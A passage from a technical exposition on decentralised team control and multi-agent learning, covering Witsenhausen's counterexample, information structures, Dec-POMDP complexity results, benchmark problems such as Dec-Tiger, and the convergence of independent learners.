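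The problem can be turned into a static team with a method that Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, trace to later work by Witsenhausen. The method treats agent 2's reading as pure noise, unaffected by agent 1, and then weights each outcome by how much more or less likely agent 1's rule makes it. The cost becomes the old quadratic multiplied by exponential weights. This product is not convex in the actions, so Radner's theorem still does not help.

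### The staircase and what it communicates

Witsenhausen beat every linear rule with a crude nonlinear rule. Agent 1 moves the state to 5 if it starts above zero and to −5 if it starts below. Agent 2 then only has to distinguish two values that are ten noise standard deviations apart, which it almost always does correctly. The total cost is 0.404. Agent 1's action tells agent 2 the sign of $X_0$, and this one bit is all agent 2 needs because the sign now determines the state.

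Bansal and Başar found that moving the state to ±3.99 instead lowers the cost to 0.365. Using more levels lowers it further, because agent 1 never has to move the state far. Suppose agent 1 moves the state to the nearest multiple of $d$, and agent 2 rounds its reading the same way. The moves add about $k^2d^2/12$ to the cost, and agent 2 makes an error of size $d$ whenever the noise exceeds $d/2$. Increasing $d$ therefore raises the cost of the moves but makes misreadings rarer. The best spacing is about 6.8, which gives a total cost of 0.185.

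| What agent 1 does | Cost of moving | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales the state by 0.958 | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Scales the state by 0.042 | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Moves it to 5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Moves it to 3.99 or −3.99 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Moves it to the nearest multiple of 6.8 | 0.154 | 0.031 | 0.185 |
| Uses a staircase with sloped steps | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |
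| Single controller with all the information | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sloped staircase comes from *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012), which also collects the earlier results for the two-level rules. The staircase has four steps on each side of zero and a cost of 0.16692462. *A Deterministic Annealing Optimization Approach for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Control Settings* (2014) lists a five-step version with a cost of 0.16692291. In *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems*, Tseng (2019) credits a later search algorithm with the best-known results.

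The steps slope because agent 1 reduces its penalty for moving the state by stopping short of the nearest level. If it leaves a fraction $s$ of the distance uncovered, this penalty falls roughly in proportion to $s$, but agent 2's error grows only with $s^2$. If agent 2 ignores the slope and guesses the middle of the step, the best fraction is $k^2/(1+k^2)$, or about 4 per cent at $k = 0.2$. As $k$ grows, this fraction approaches 1 and agent 1 leaves the state alone. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, give a similar explanation, with nearly flat steps when effort is lightly penalised and a slope near one when it is heavily penalised. Wu and Verdú, in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, prove that agent 1's optimal rule is strictly increasing, which rules out perfectly flat steps.

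A linear team falls short of a central controller by 0.96. At most 0.167 of that is information loss, because a nonlinear team with exactly the same information can come within 0.167 of the central controller. The rest, at least 83 per cent of the shortfall, comes from allowing only linear rules. In the terms used earlier, that part is learning loss, and neither more data nor longer training would remove it while the rules stay linear. An engineer who compares only the linear team with the central controller may well blame the shortfall on missing information.

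### How search and learning methods found it

Researchers have used learning methods to find signalling solutions to this problem. In 2001 Baglietto and colleagues optimised neural networks for it and reached a cost of 0.1701. Kron and colleagues credit them with discovering that the steps should slope. Li, Marden and Shamma, in *Learning Approaches to the Witsenhausen Counterexample From a View of Potential Games*, rewrote the problem as a game whose players learn by responding to a fading memory of past play. They reached a cost of 0.1670790, the lowest at the time.

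Kron and colleagues improve one agent's rule at a time while they hold the other fixed. They start at $k = 3$, where agent 1 should do very little, and lower $k$ in stages to 0.2. The steps appear when $k$ reaches 0.4 to 0.6. The linear solutions already pass the one-agent-at-a-time test, and with exact arithmetic each reply to a linear rule would be linear, so the procedure would never produce a nonlinear rule. But it works on a grid of points, and the steps presumably grow from the grid's small irregularities.

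All of these methods use the problem's equations to calculate the expected cost of a proposed rule, and in most cases also agent 2's best reply to it. Agents that learn from experience in a deployed system have a harder task, because each sees only the outcomes of its own trials while the other agent's behaviour is also changing.

### Where linear rules stop being best

Witsenhausen showed that linear rules are not always optimal, but for decades nobody knew exactly when they are. Earlier work had shown that they fail when the initial uncertainty is large and $k$ is below about 0.564. In October 2026, Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved where the boundary lies. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for every positive $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal exactly when $k$ is at least

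$$k_c(\sigma) = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \qquad \text{where } \sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1 \text{ and } 0<q<1.$$

| Initial standard deviation $\sigma$ | Linear rules are optimal for $k$ of at least |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 1.98 |
| Limit for very large $\sigma$ | 2 |

When the initial uncertainty is large, some form of nonlinear signalling improves performance unless a unit of agent 1's squared effort is weighted about four times as heavily as a unit of squared error. The standard example, with $k = 0.2$, is well within the range where nonlinear signalling helps.

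The proof looks at very rare, extreme starting states. Suppose agent 1's best rule were roughly linear far from zero. Agent 1 could then change the rule to send every state beyond some distant point $T$ to a single point slightly farther out. Agent 2 would know that a reading near that point almost certainly came from it, so it could remove its error. Lu and Li work out when this reduction in error outweighs the added penalty for moving the states. They then use a separate argument about probability distributions to show that if this change brings no improvement, no other rule can beat the linear one.

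Below the boundary, agent 1's optimal rule also makes the ratio of $X_1$ to $X_0$ keep swinging between two different limits, however far $X_0$ is from zero, as if the staircase went on forever with ever larger steps. Mathematicians call a function "tame" if it belongs to a certain broad family in which this kind of endless oscillation is impossible. Polynomials are tame, as are functions made of finitely many polynomial pieces and finite neural networks with ordinary activation functions such as ReLU or tanh. Lu and Li prove that no tame function is exactly optimal for agent 1 below the boundary.

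This has very little practical effect on training a network. At $\sigma = 5$, the state starts more than 25 units from zero less than once in a million trials, so the rule's behavior there hardly affects the expected cost. Lu and Li say that their result does not show any performance gap for tame approximations. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) proves that rules with finitely many levels can come as close to the optimum as one likes. Every such rule is tame, so tame rules can be as good as needed even though there is no best one. Calculations by Kron and colleagues show how quickly the cost settles. A grid with a spacing of 0.25 gives a cost of 0.1787, and a grid four times finer gives 0.1673.

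Near the boundary, even the choice between linear and nonlinear rules may hardly matter. Lu and Li ran a direct numerical search for rules better than the best linear one at 192 combinations of $k$ and $\sigma$. They found an improvement at only 39 of the 106 combinations below the boundary. The theorem guarantees an improvement at the other 67 too, but it may be confined to states so rare that the search missed it. Above the boundary they found no improvement, as expected.

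Zhao and colleagues concluded from simulations that linear rules are suboptimal for every positive $k$ when $\sigma^2 = 10$. This contradicts the theorem, under which linear rules are optimal at that value of $\sigma^2$ once $k$ reaches about 1.95. The theorem is almost certainly right, because when effort is penalized very heavily, agent 1 should make only a tiny adjustment, and a short calculation shows that the most useful one is proportional to the state.

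### How far a simple staircase can be from the best

Nobody knows the exact decentralised optimum at the standard parameters, so 0.167 might be well above it. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) derives a lower limit on the cost of any pair of rules. It also shows numerically that the cost of using evenly spaced levels is at most 8 times this limit, whatever $k$ and $\sigma$ are. At the standard parameters, the information loss is therefore between about 0.02 and 0.167.

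A factor of 8 is a loose guarantee, but linear rules have none. At $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 500$, the best linear rule has a cost of about 1. A staircase rule with levels spaced 9.92 apart has a cost of 0.00089, and no rule can have a cost below 0.00032. The best linear cost is therefore more than a thousand times the staircase cost, which is within a factor of three of the best possible. Grover and colleagues credit Mitter and Sahai with proving that the ratio of linear to staircase costs can be arbitrarily large.

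The guarantees are tighter when the state is a long list of numbers rather than a single number. Each agent can treat the list as a whole, much as an error-correcting code protects a whole block of data. For very long lists, staircase-like rules come within a factor of 4.45 of the optimum. A combination of linear rules and more elaborate codes comes within a factor of 2, and a better lower limit on the optimum later reduced that factor to 1.3.

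Some control theorists doubt that the problem matters in practice. Grover and colleagues report that linear rules become optimal again when designs are judged by their worst-case response to disturbances, and that this led Doyle to question whether the counterexample was relevant. They reply that a worst-case design spends resources guarding against events that cannot happen, and that even with a simple bound on the noise, staircase rules can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. For agents trained to maximise an average reward, average performance is the natural measure anyway.

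Longer chains are harder still. In Zhu and Başar's version, each middle agent reads the state its predecessor left, then must use one action both to improve that state and to make it readable for its successor. They give exact results for chains in which every agent but the last must use a linear rule. With three agents, they found a case with three local minima, where the best one switches abruptly at two values of the initial variance. A chain tuned for one set of conditions may therefore need a completely different division of work when conditions change slightly. They also prove that linear signalling becomes useless as the initial uncertainty grows, and the best linear chain then does no better than one in which only the last agent acts.

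### When later agents know what earlier agents knew

The difficulty depends on the cost as well as the information structure. Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* keeps the information structure and changes the cost. Agent 1 now sends a number over a noisy line, the cost includes the square of that number, and agent 2 has to guess $X_0$ instead of the number sent. The best rules are then linear. The cost no longer contains the product of the two agents' actions that appeared when agent 2 had to match the state agent 1 left behind. Linear rules are also best if the agents are opponents and agent 1 wants to make agent 2's error large.

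Engineers can rarely change the payoff, but they can often change who knows what. In 1972, Ho and Chu identified the condition that matters, which is that information is partially nested. This means that whenever one agent's action affects what another agent observes, the second agent also knows everything the first one knew when it acted. Mahajan and colleagues call this "quasi-classical", which is Witsenhausen's own term. Witsenhausen's problem violates the condition because agent 1's move affects $Y$, but agent 2 does not know $X_0$.

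Suppose agent 2 did know $X_0$. It could then work out $U_1$ from agent 1's rule and subtract it from its reading, which leaves $X_0 + N$. This corrected reading does not depend on what agent 1 did, and the correction loses no information. Ho and Chu apply the same step to every agent in turn, which produces a static team, so with Gaussian uncertainty and a convex quadratic cost the best policies are linear again. Signalling has no purpose, because any agent who could receive a signal already has the information it would carry.

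Partial nesting makes the best policies easy to find, but the information loss can still be large. The two servers from the previous section satisfy the condition because neither affects what the other sees, yet they could lose 81 per cent.

In a deployed system, the condition requires a log of what each agent observed, which must reach every agent affected by its action before the affected agent acts. The later agent also needs to know the earlier agent's rule or see its action. If the earlier agent has just received a software update, an old copy of its rule will give the wrong correction. A log of actions alone does not satisfy the condition, and it can lead an agent to use its actions to signal what it observed. If agent 2 in Witsenhausen's problem could read $U_1$ exactly, agent 1 could add a thousandth of $X_0$ to the state for a penalty of one millionth. Agent 2 could then multiply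 the logged number by a thousand to recover $X_0$, and therefore the state, although the adjustments would look pointless to anyone else reading the log.

Whether information is partially nested also depends on how long it takes to share. If every agent's observations and actions reach all the others one step later, they arrive no later than any effect of those actions, and the information is partially nested. If they take two steps, an action can affect a neighbour's readings before the neighbour knows the reason for the action. Telsang and colleagues note that static team theory handles a one-step delay but that longer delays "remain a challenge", which they attribute especially to a counterexample by Varaiya and Walrand. Whether a delay is harmless depends on how fast physical effects spread. For example, a log that arrives an hour late may still be useful for tracking wear in a bridge,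 but not for managing the load on a server.

The link also has to be reliable. Grover and colleagues cite a result by Rotkowitz and Lall that linear rules are optimal if the agents have a very fast, perfect channel. Martins showed that linear rules can again be suboptimal when the channel is noisy. They use such a channel badly because they mostly transmit the leading digits of the state, which agent 2 can already read from its own sensor. If the initial uncertainty is large enough, a staircase rule that ignores the channel can do better than linear rules that use it.

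### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Many teams share some of their information but not enough for partial nesting. Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis developed a method for these teams that uses an imaginary coordinator, who sees only the information common to all the agents. The coordinator gives each agent a rule that assigns an action to every possible private observation, because the right action may depend on something only that agent has seen.

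Agent $m$'s policy is a function $a_m = \pi_m(c, p_m)$, where $c$ is the common information and $p_m$ is what agent $m$ alone knows. Once $c$ is fixed, the policy depends only on $p_m$, which makes it the kind of rule the coordinator hands out. The coordinator can therefore reproduce any combination of agent policies. The agents can also reproduce the coordinator's strategy without a real coordinator, because each of them knows $c$ and can work out which rules the coordinator would have chosen. The coordinator's optimum is therefore the same as the decentralised optimum.

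Because the coordinator is a single decision maker with a perfect memory, the standard methods for one agent apply. It tracks the probabilities of the hidden state and of the agents' private observations, and updates them when new common information arrives. In the machine with the visible inspector, it first gives agent 1 the rule "order an inspection if your part has failed". If the inspector comes, the coordinator knows that part 1 has failed and gives agent 2 the rule "repair your part if it has failed". Otherwise it tells agent 2 to do nothing. The coordinator never learns the condition of part 2. Signalling needs no special treatment, because the coordinator chose agent 1's rule and so knows what an inspection means.

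The method helps to find the best policies for the information that the agents have, but it does not reduce the information loss. It helps less when the agents have little information in common. In Witsenhausen's problem, their only common information is the problem itself, so the coordinator has to choose both agents' complete rules in advance, which is the original problem.

To use the method, a designer should let the agents pool their observations regularly so that each agent has few private observations at any time. If each observation has two possible values and each agent has three possible actions, an agent has 9 possible rules for choosing an action when only its latest observation is private, and about 43 million when its last four are. Planning slows down as the number of possible rules grows.

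The shared record also has to be the same for every agent. Suppose agent 2 sometimes fails to notice the inspector. When it misses a visit, it assumes that part 1 works and leaves part 2 broken, so the machine stops if both parts have failed. The expected cost rises from 0.30 by 0.0225 for every percentage point of missed visits. If agent 2 misses more than about 9 per cent of them, the team would do better to ignore the signal and have agent 1 repair its own part.

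## How hard it is to compute the best divided policy

To calculate the information loss, a designer first has to find the decentralised optimum, and most teams have no formula for it. Computer scientists have worked out how hard this calculation can get. Their results measure the work of finding the best policies, which can be enormous even when the team loses no performance, so they don't show how badly divided teams perform.

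Complexity results apply to families of problems that contain ever larger cases. Here, a family consists of all teams of some kind, and the question for each team is whether some set of policies earns at least a given amount. The family is in the class P if an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the team's description. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. NEXP allows exponentially long proofs and exponential time to check them. A family is in PSPACE if an algorithm can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A family is hard for a class if an algorithm can translate every family in the class into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

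These results describe the worst case. A NEXP-complete family can include many teams that a laptop solves in a second, and complexity classes apply to families of problems, not to a single machine with four parts.

### A hard team that may lose nothing

Computing the best policy can be hard even for static teams. Lall's *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that the best policies are linear in Radner's Gaussian quadratic teams, but that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem NP-hard. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) cites a similar result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, which holds even for two agents when one has only two actions and the other has three.

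Map colouring shows why the problem is hard. Suppose an examiner privately names a region of a map to each of two agents, either the same region to both or two neighbouring regions. Each agent replies with one of three colours. The team earns 1 if the colours match for the same region or differ for neighbouring regions, and 0 otherwise. The agents can earn 1 every time only if they have agreed beforehand on a three-colouring of the whole map in which no neighbours match. Deciding whether a map has such a colouring is NP-complete, so finding the team's best policies is at least as hard.

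A single controller hears both names and always earns 1. If the map has a valid colouring, the divided team can also earn 1, so its information loss is zero however long the colouring takes to find. On any other map, the agents can agree on a colouring that gets at least two thirds of the borders right, so they lose at most a third. With a fourth colour, every map has a valid colouring and fast algorithms find one.

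### Counting the policies

In a team that acts over time, each agent needs an action for every private history it might have. Take two agents with two actions each, and suppose that after every step each agent gets one of two possible readings. An agent makes one choice for the first step, two for the second (one per reading), four for the third and eight for the fourth. A four-step policy therefore consists of 15 choices per agent, or 30 for the team, and there are $2^{30}$ ways to make them. For $m$ agents with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations each, Oliehoek and Spaan (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, give the number of joint policies over $h$ steps as

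$$|A|^{\,m(|O|^h-1)/(|O|-1)}.$$

| Steps | Choices per agent | Joint policies | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 64 | – |
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 | – |
| 4 | 15 | 1.07 billion | 1 second |
| 5 | 31 | $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 146 years |
| 6 | 63 | $8.5 \times 10^{37}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ years |

The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, because it grows exponentially with the number of histories, which itself grows exponentially with the horizon.

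The number of policies alone doesn't explain the difficulty. A single controller that sees both readings has even more policies to choose from, about $10^{51}$ over four steps, but it can find the best one with only about 17,000 comparisons. It works backwards from the last step and picks the best joint action for each history separately. There are 4,369 possible histories of joint actions and readings, with four joint actions to compare at each.

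The divided team has no such shortcut, because agent 1's best action after a given history depends on what agent 2 would do after each history agent 2 might have had, and agent 2's best actions depend in turn on agent 1's. Oliehoek and Vlassis point out in *Q-value Heuristics for Approximate Solutions of Dec-POMDPs* that the likelihood of each history at the last step also depends on the earlier policies, which a solver working backwards has not chosen yet.

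### The NEXP result and what its proof shows about losses

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. With a single controller, the problem is P-complete if the controller sees the full state and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part of it.

The proof uses a much larger version of the map puzzle, in which tiles must cover a grid of $n$ by $n$ squares. Rules specify which types of tile may go next to or below each other and which type goes in the first corner. Bernstein and colleagues construct a team in which two squares are chosen at random and each agent learns the coordinates of one square, a binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile. The team receives a penalty of 1 if the two tiles break a rule, or if they differ when the squares are the same. The team can guarantee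 avoiding the penalty only if a valid tiling of the whole grid exists.

With $n = 1{,}024$, revealing the digits takes 40 steps and the grid has over a million squares. The description of the team stays short because the state records only how the two squares are related, not their positions. A short description can therefore specify an exponentially large puzzle, and the agents' policies have to contain its solution.

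The information loss in this construction is tiny. The answers affect the score only if the two squares are the same, if the second is directly to the right of or below the first, or if the first is the corner. The chance that any of these holds is less than $4/n^2$. Even agents that name tiles at random therefore come within $4/n^2$ of a perfect score, or about four millionths for the million-square grid. If a valid tiling exists, the best divided policies lose nothing.

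Every policy is nearly perfect in this construction, so it doesn't show that good approximations are hard to find. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that they can be hard to find. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) states that finding policies within a margin $\epsilon$ of the optimum is NEXP-hard too. But how strict a fixed margin is depends on the units of the payoff. Multiplying the tiling penalty by $n^4$ makes the description only a few digits longer, but raises the expected penalty for every imperfect tiling to at least 1. An engineer would usually care more about the margin as a share of what is at stake.

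With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it correctly for every team. This is true even of a single controller that sees only part of the state, and Bernstein and colleagues take their result from Madani and others' proof of that case. If later rewards count for less, a planner can avoid this difficulty by looking only a limited number of steps ahead and accepting a small error. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after the first 90 steps make up less than 1 per cent of the largest possible total.

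None of these results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The proof that Dec-POMDPs have no polynomial-time algorithm relies on the theorem that P and NEXP are different. A polynomial-time algorithm for the map-colouring team would still require P = NP. Bernstein and colleagues thought it likely that Dec-POMDPs take doubly exponential time in the worst case, but this is still unproved, and the refutation does not settle it.

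### Teams that are easier to plan for

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for features that make planning easier. In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible, and each knows its own position but not the other's. Neither robot's moves affect where the other ends up or what it sees, and the two positions together give the complete state. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that an agent in such a team needs only its own current state and the time, not its history. For an agent with two possible states and ten steps, this cuts a policy from 1,023 choices to at most 20. Planning is then NP-complete, still hard but much easier than NEXP.

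Having a goal to reach doesn't reduce the complexity by itself, but it helps if the agents are also independent in this way. If two robots have only one possible meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each should take its own quickest route, and planning is P-complete. With several possible meeting places, a planner can work out the routes to each and pick the best, provided that neither robot would gain by changing its destination on the way.

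The four-part maintenance system narrowly fails to meet these conditions. Each agent sees only its own part, but inspections are sometimes wrong, so even all four agents together can't be certain of the state. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether planning for such teams is easier than NEXP, but conjectured that the best policies depend on the whole history of observations.

Communication helps most when sending messages has no penalty and the messages always reveal the full state, because planning is then P-complete. If sending a message lowers the team's reward, the agents also have to plan when to send one, and Goldman and Zilberstein find that the worst case is then no easier than without messages.

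Even agents that share all their readings may not know the state. In that case they face the same problem as a single controller with imperfect sensors, which is PSPACE-complete. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-agent RL with (Quasi-)Efficiency*, therefore assume that the agents share enough to limit what each knows privately, and that their observations are informative enough to distinguish between states. Under these assumptions and some further conditions on the team's structure, a planner can find nearly optimal policies in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial, roughly like $n^{\log n}$, but far more slowly than an exponential. Liu and Zhang also give bounds for agents that must learn the model from experience.

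Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that even a single controller with informative sensors can't plan in polynomial time in the worst case. The hypothesis no longer supports this lower bound, so a polynomial-time method may exist.

### What sharing is worth on standard test problems

Finding the best divided policy for a Gaussian quadratic team of 100 agents takes only 100 linear equations, but the team loses 90 per cent of its payoff when the loads are independent and the interaction is strong ($q = 0.9$). Dec-POMDP test problems also show that a small problem can have a large loss.

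The best known of them is Dec-Tiger. Two agents stand in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent either opens a door or listens. If both listen, each privately hears which door the tiger is behind, with 85 per cent accuracy. Once either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed again at random. The team scores 20 if both agents open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger door, −100 if they open different doors, and −2 if both listen. If only one agent opens a door, the team scores 9 for the treasure and −101 for the tiger.

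Oliehoek and Vlassis compare what the team can earn over three steps with different information.

| What the agents know | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Where the tiger is, from the second step on | 38 |
| Each other's readings immediately | 13.02 |
| Each other's readings one step late | 8.82 |
| Only their own readings | 5.19 |

The centralised optimum, for a single controller that has both agents' readings but cannot see behind the doors, is 13.02. The information loss is 7.83, or 60 per cent of that optimum. A team that only listened would earn −6, and the loss is 41 per cent of the difference between that score and the centralised optimum.

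The best plan in both cases is to listen twice and then decide. With shared readings, the agents have four readings between them and open the door that most of them indicate, or listen again if the readings are tied. Both agents open the treasure door 89 per cent of the time. With private readings, each agent opens a door only if its own two readings agree. Both open the treasure door only 52 per cent of the time. In another 37 per cent of cases, one agent opens it while the other is still listening, so the team earns 9 instead of 20. The agents also open different doors about 3 per cent of the time, which alone reduces the expected payoff by 3.25.

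The loss persists over longer horizons. In *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis calculate payoffs over five steps of 26.80 with immediate sharing and 10.68 with a one-step delay. Agents that never share can't beat the delayed result, so they lose at least 60 per cent of the payoff with immediate sharing. Over 50 steps, Koops and colleagues list a divided policy worth 81.0 and an upper limit of 101.3 for any divided policy. Between 5 and 15 steps, each extra step adds about 6.7 to the payoff with immediate sharing. If that continues, the payoff reaches roughly 325 after 50 steps, and even the best divided policy loses more than two thirds of it.

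Dec-Tiger has only two states. Some larger problems have much smaller losses, as results from Koops and colleagues show.

| Problem | Steps | Best divided policy found | Upper limit for any divided policy | Controller that sees the full state | Information loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Pushing | 100 | 2433.5 | 2453.4 | 2628.1 | 7% |
| Mars | 100 | 249.9 | 265.7 | 289.0 | 14% |
| Grid | 50 | 40.49 | 47.21 | 48.81 | 17% |

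The last column overstates the loss, because a controller that sees the full state has more information than the agents have between them. In Box Pushing, an older exact solver could not calculate even an upper limit beyond ten steps, yet the team loses at most 7 per cent over a hundred steps. The solver's failure is therefore not evidence that the robots need a better radio link.

### How solvers get around the worst case

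Many exact solvers build on a search method called multi-agent A*, which constructs the agents' policies one decision at a time and always extends the partial set that looks most promising. To judge a partial set, the solver calculates how much reward the team could still get if its members had more information than they have, for instance if they could see each other's readings. This estimate is never too low, so the search can stop once a complete set of policies matches the highest estimate among the remaining partial sets.

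A larger information loss makes this search longer, because the solver has to examine every partial set whose estimate is higher than the true optimum, and there are more of these when extra information is worth a lot. But a small loss doesn't guarantee a quick search. In the tiling team, almost every partial tiling has an estimate close to a perfect score, including those that lead to a dead end.

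Older versions of the search chose the actions for all of an agent's histories at one time step together, so each branch had a doubly exponential number of options. Koops, Jansen and colleagues avoid this in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\*, for Dec-POMDPs* by choosing one action for one history at a time. Koops (2025) reports exact solutions for longer horizons than before on all the hard test problems.

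For still longer horizons, Koops and colleagues give up the guarantee of finding the optimum. Their agents remember only their last few observations, usually two or three, and the solver limits how many partial policies it examines. A separate search calculates an upper limit on performance by assuming that the agents learn the full state every few steps. In Box Pushing with 100 steps, the more thorough policy searches take 401 seconds in total and come within 1 per cent of that limit. This is consistent with the NEXP result, because Box Pushing is a single problem in which recent observations happen to be enough to do well.

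Finding a good set of policies is often easier than proving that nothing better exists. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* notes that approximate methods find the optimal solution to Dec-Tiger at the short horizons it tests. One early method, JESP, stops at any person-by-person optimal set, so it can get stuck at a suboptimal one, as in the two-part machine example where the wrong agent did the repairs.

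Grid is harder for the approximate search. Koops and colleagues explain that its best long-run policies need actions that look poor in the short run, while their search mostly scores a choice by the next few steps. The 40.49 in the table comes from an older genetic algorithm, and the new solver's thorough search ran out of memory at that horizon. These results don't show how much of the gap between 40.49 and 48.81 comes from missing information. If the true decentralised optimum is close to 47.21, most of the gap comes from poor planning.

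## What goes wrong when the policies are learned

The solvers in the previous section start from a complete description of the team. Most deployed agents have to learn by trial and error instead, and their performance can fall well below the decentralised optimum even when they have all the information they need. This shortfall is the learning loss.

### How separate agents learn

Engineers train separate agents in two main ways. In fully separate training, each agent adjusts its policy using only its own observations and the rewards it receives. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the agents practise together in a simulator, and the training program can use all the agents' observations and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own information.

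Many of the algorithms are actor-critic methods. The actor is the agent's policy network, and the critic is a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. Training makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than the critic's estimate. In centralised training, the critic can take the state of the whole system as input, because the agents don't need the critic after training.

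A shared reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed to it. This is the credit assignment problem. Suppose each of 100 agents randomly adds one unit to the reward or takes one away. The other 99 choices look like noise to any one agent, with a standard deviation of about 10 units, so it needs about a hundred times as many trials to judge its own action as it would with a single partner.

Each agent's environment also keeps changing, because its partners are learning too. In the two-part machine, one working part is enough, a repair costs 1 and a breakdown costs 10. If both parts have failed and agent 1 does nothing, agent 2 gains 9 by repairing. Once agent 1 has learned to repair, the same action by agent 2 wastes 1. Agent 2's earlier experience is now misleading, although the machine has not changed.

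Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, finds the right values for a single learner in fixed surroundings if the learner tries every action often enough. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, point out that this guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn at once.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

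Learners with a shared payoff usually settle down. Claus and Boutilier proved that agents repeating a single joint decision reach an equilibrium, provided that they gradually explore less and choose the actions that look best. In a team, an equilibrium is a person-by-person optimal set of policies.

*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) proves that learning converges to an equilibrium for teams whose actions change a state that every agent can observe. The model in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) is closer to the maintenance system. Each component has its own hidden state, and only the rewards link the components. Agents that never communicate reach an approximate equilibrium if old observations lose relevance fast enough. The computing time doesn't grow exponentially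 with the number of agents.

Under conditions like Radner's, agents that reach an equilibrium have also reached the team optimum. In the two-server example, let agent $i$ use the rule $a_i = b_i m_i$. Agent 1's best coefficient is $b_1 = 1 - qr\,b_2$, so if the agents take turns choosing their best reply to each other, each reply multiplies the distance from the team optimum by $|qr|$. With $q = r = 0.9$, the distance falls below 1 per cent of its starting value after 22 replies. With $r = 0$, each agent finds its best rule at the first attempt, even though the information loss at $q = 0.9$ is 81 per cent.

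On/off decisions such as repairs don't meet these conditions. A team can settle on the equilibrium in which the agent with the expensive repairs does all the repairs, at three times the lowest achievable cost, and that outcome would still satisfy the theorems. Some planning methods that start from a full model have the same limit. The method in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), for instance, is designed to find a locally optimal solution in polynomial time.

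*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) presents a method that guarantees independent learners the team optimum. The agents evaluate their current policies on a fast timescale and explore new ones on a slower timescale. But the guarantee requires every agent to observe the global state, which the maintenance agents can't do.

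Many modern algorithms improve a policy in small steps, always in the direction that raises the expected reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, show how this can fail even when the agents see everything. Two agents each choose X or Y. The team earns 2 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y, and 0 otherwise. If they choose X with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected reward is

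$$J = 2p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Agent 1's benefit from choosing X more often is $3p_2 - 1$, which is positive only if agent 2 chooses X more than a third of the time. If both start below a third, each learns to choose X even less, and the team ends up with a reward of 1. A central learner that picks the pair of actions directly can't get stuck like this, because its expected reward is a weighted average of the four payoffs, and shifting probability to the best pair always raises it.

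Zhang and colleagues also construct a case with a hidden state in which an agent's gradient is zero although it could do better by changing only its own policy. The example proves that a zero gradient guarantees very little. But the policy at that point is the agent's worst, and a little noise would be enough to move it away, so real learners would be unlikely to stay there.

### The Climb Game

In Claus and Boutilier's best-known example, two agents each choose one of three actions without observing anything, and the team's payoff depends only on the pair of actions they choose.

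| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 1 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents don't know the payoffs and start by choosing almost at random. They then move away from the best pair.

1. Against a random partner, agent 1 earns an average of −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. Agent 2 earns −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore come to prefer C, and the team earns 5.
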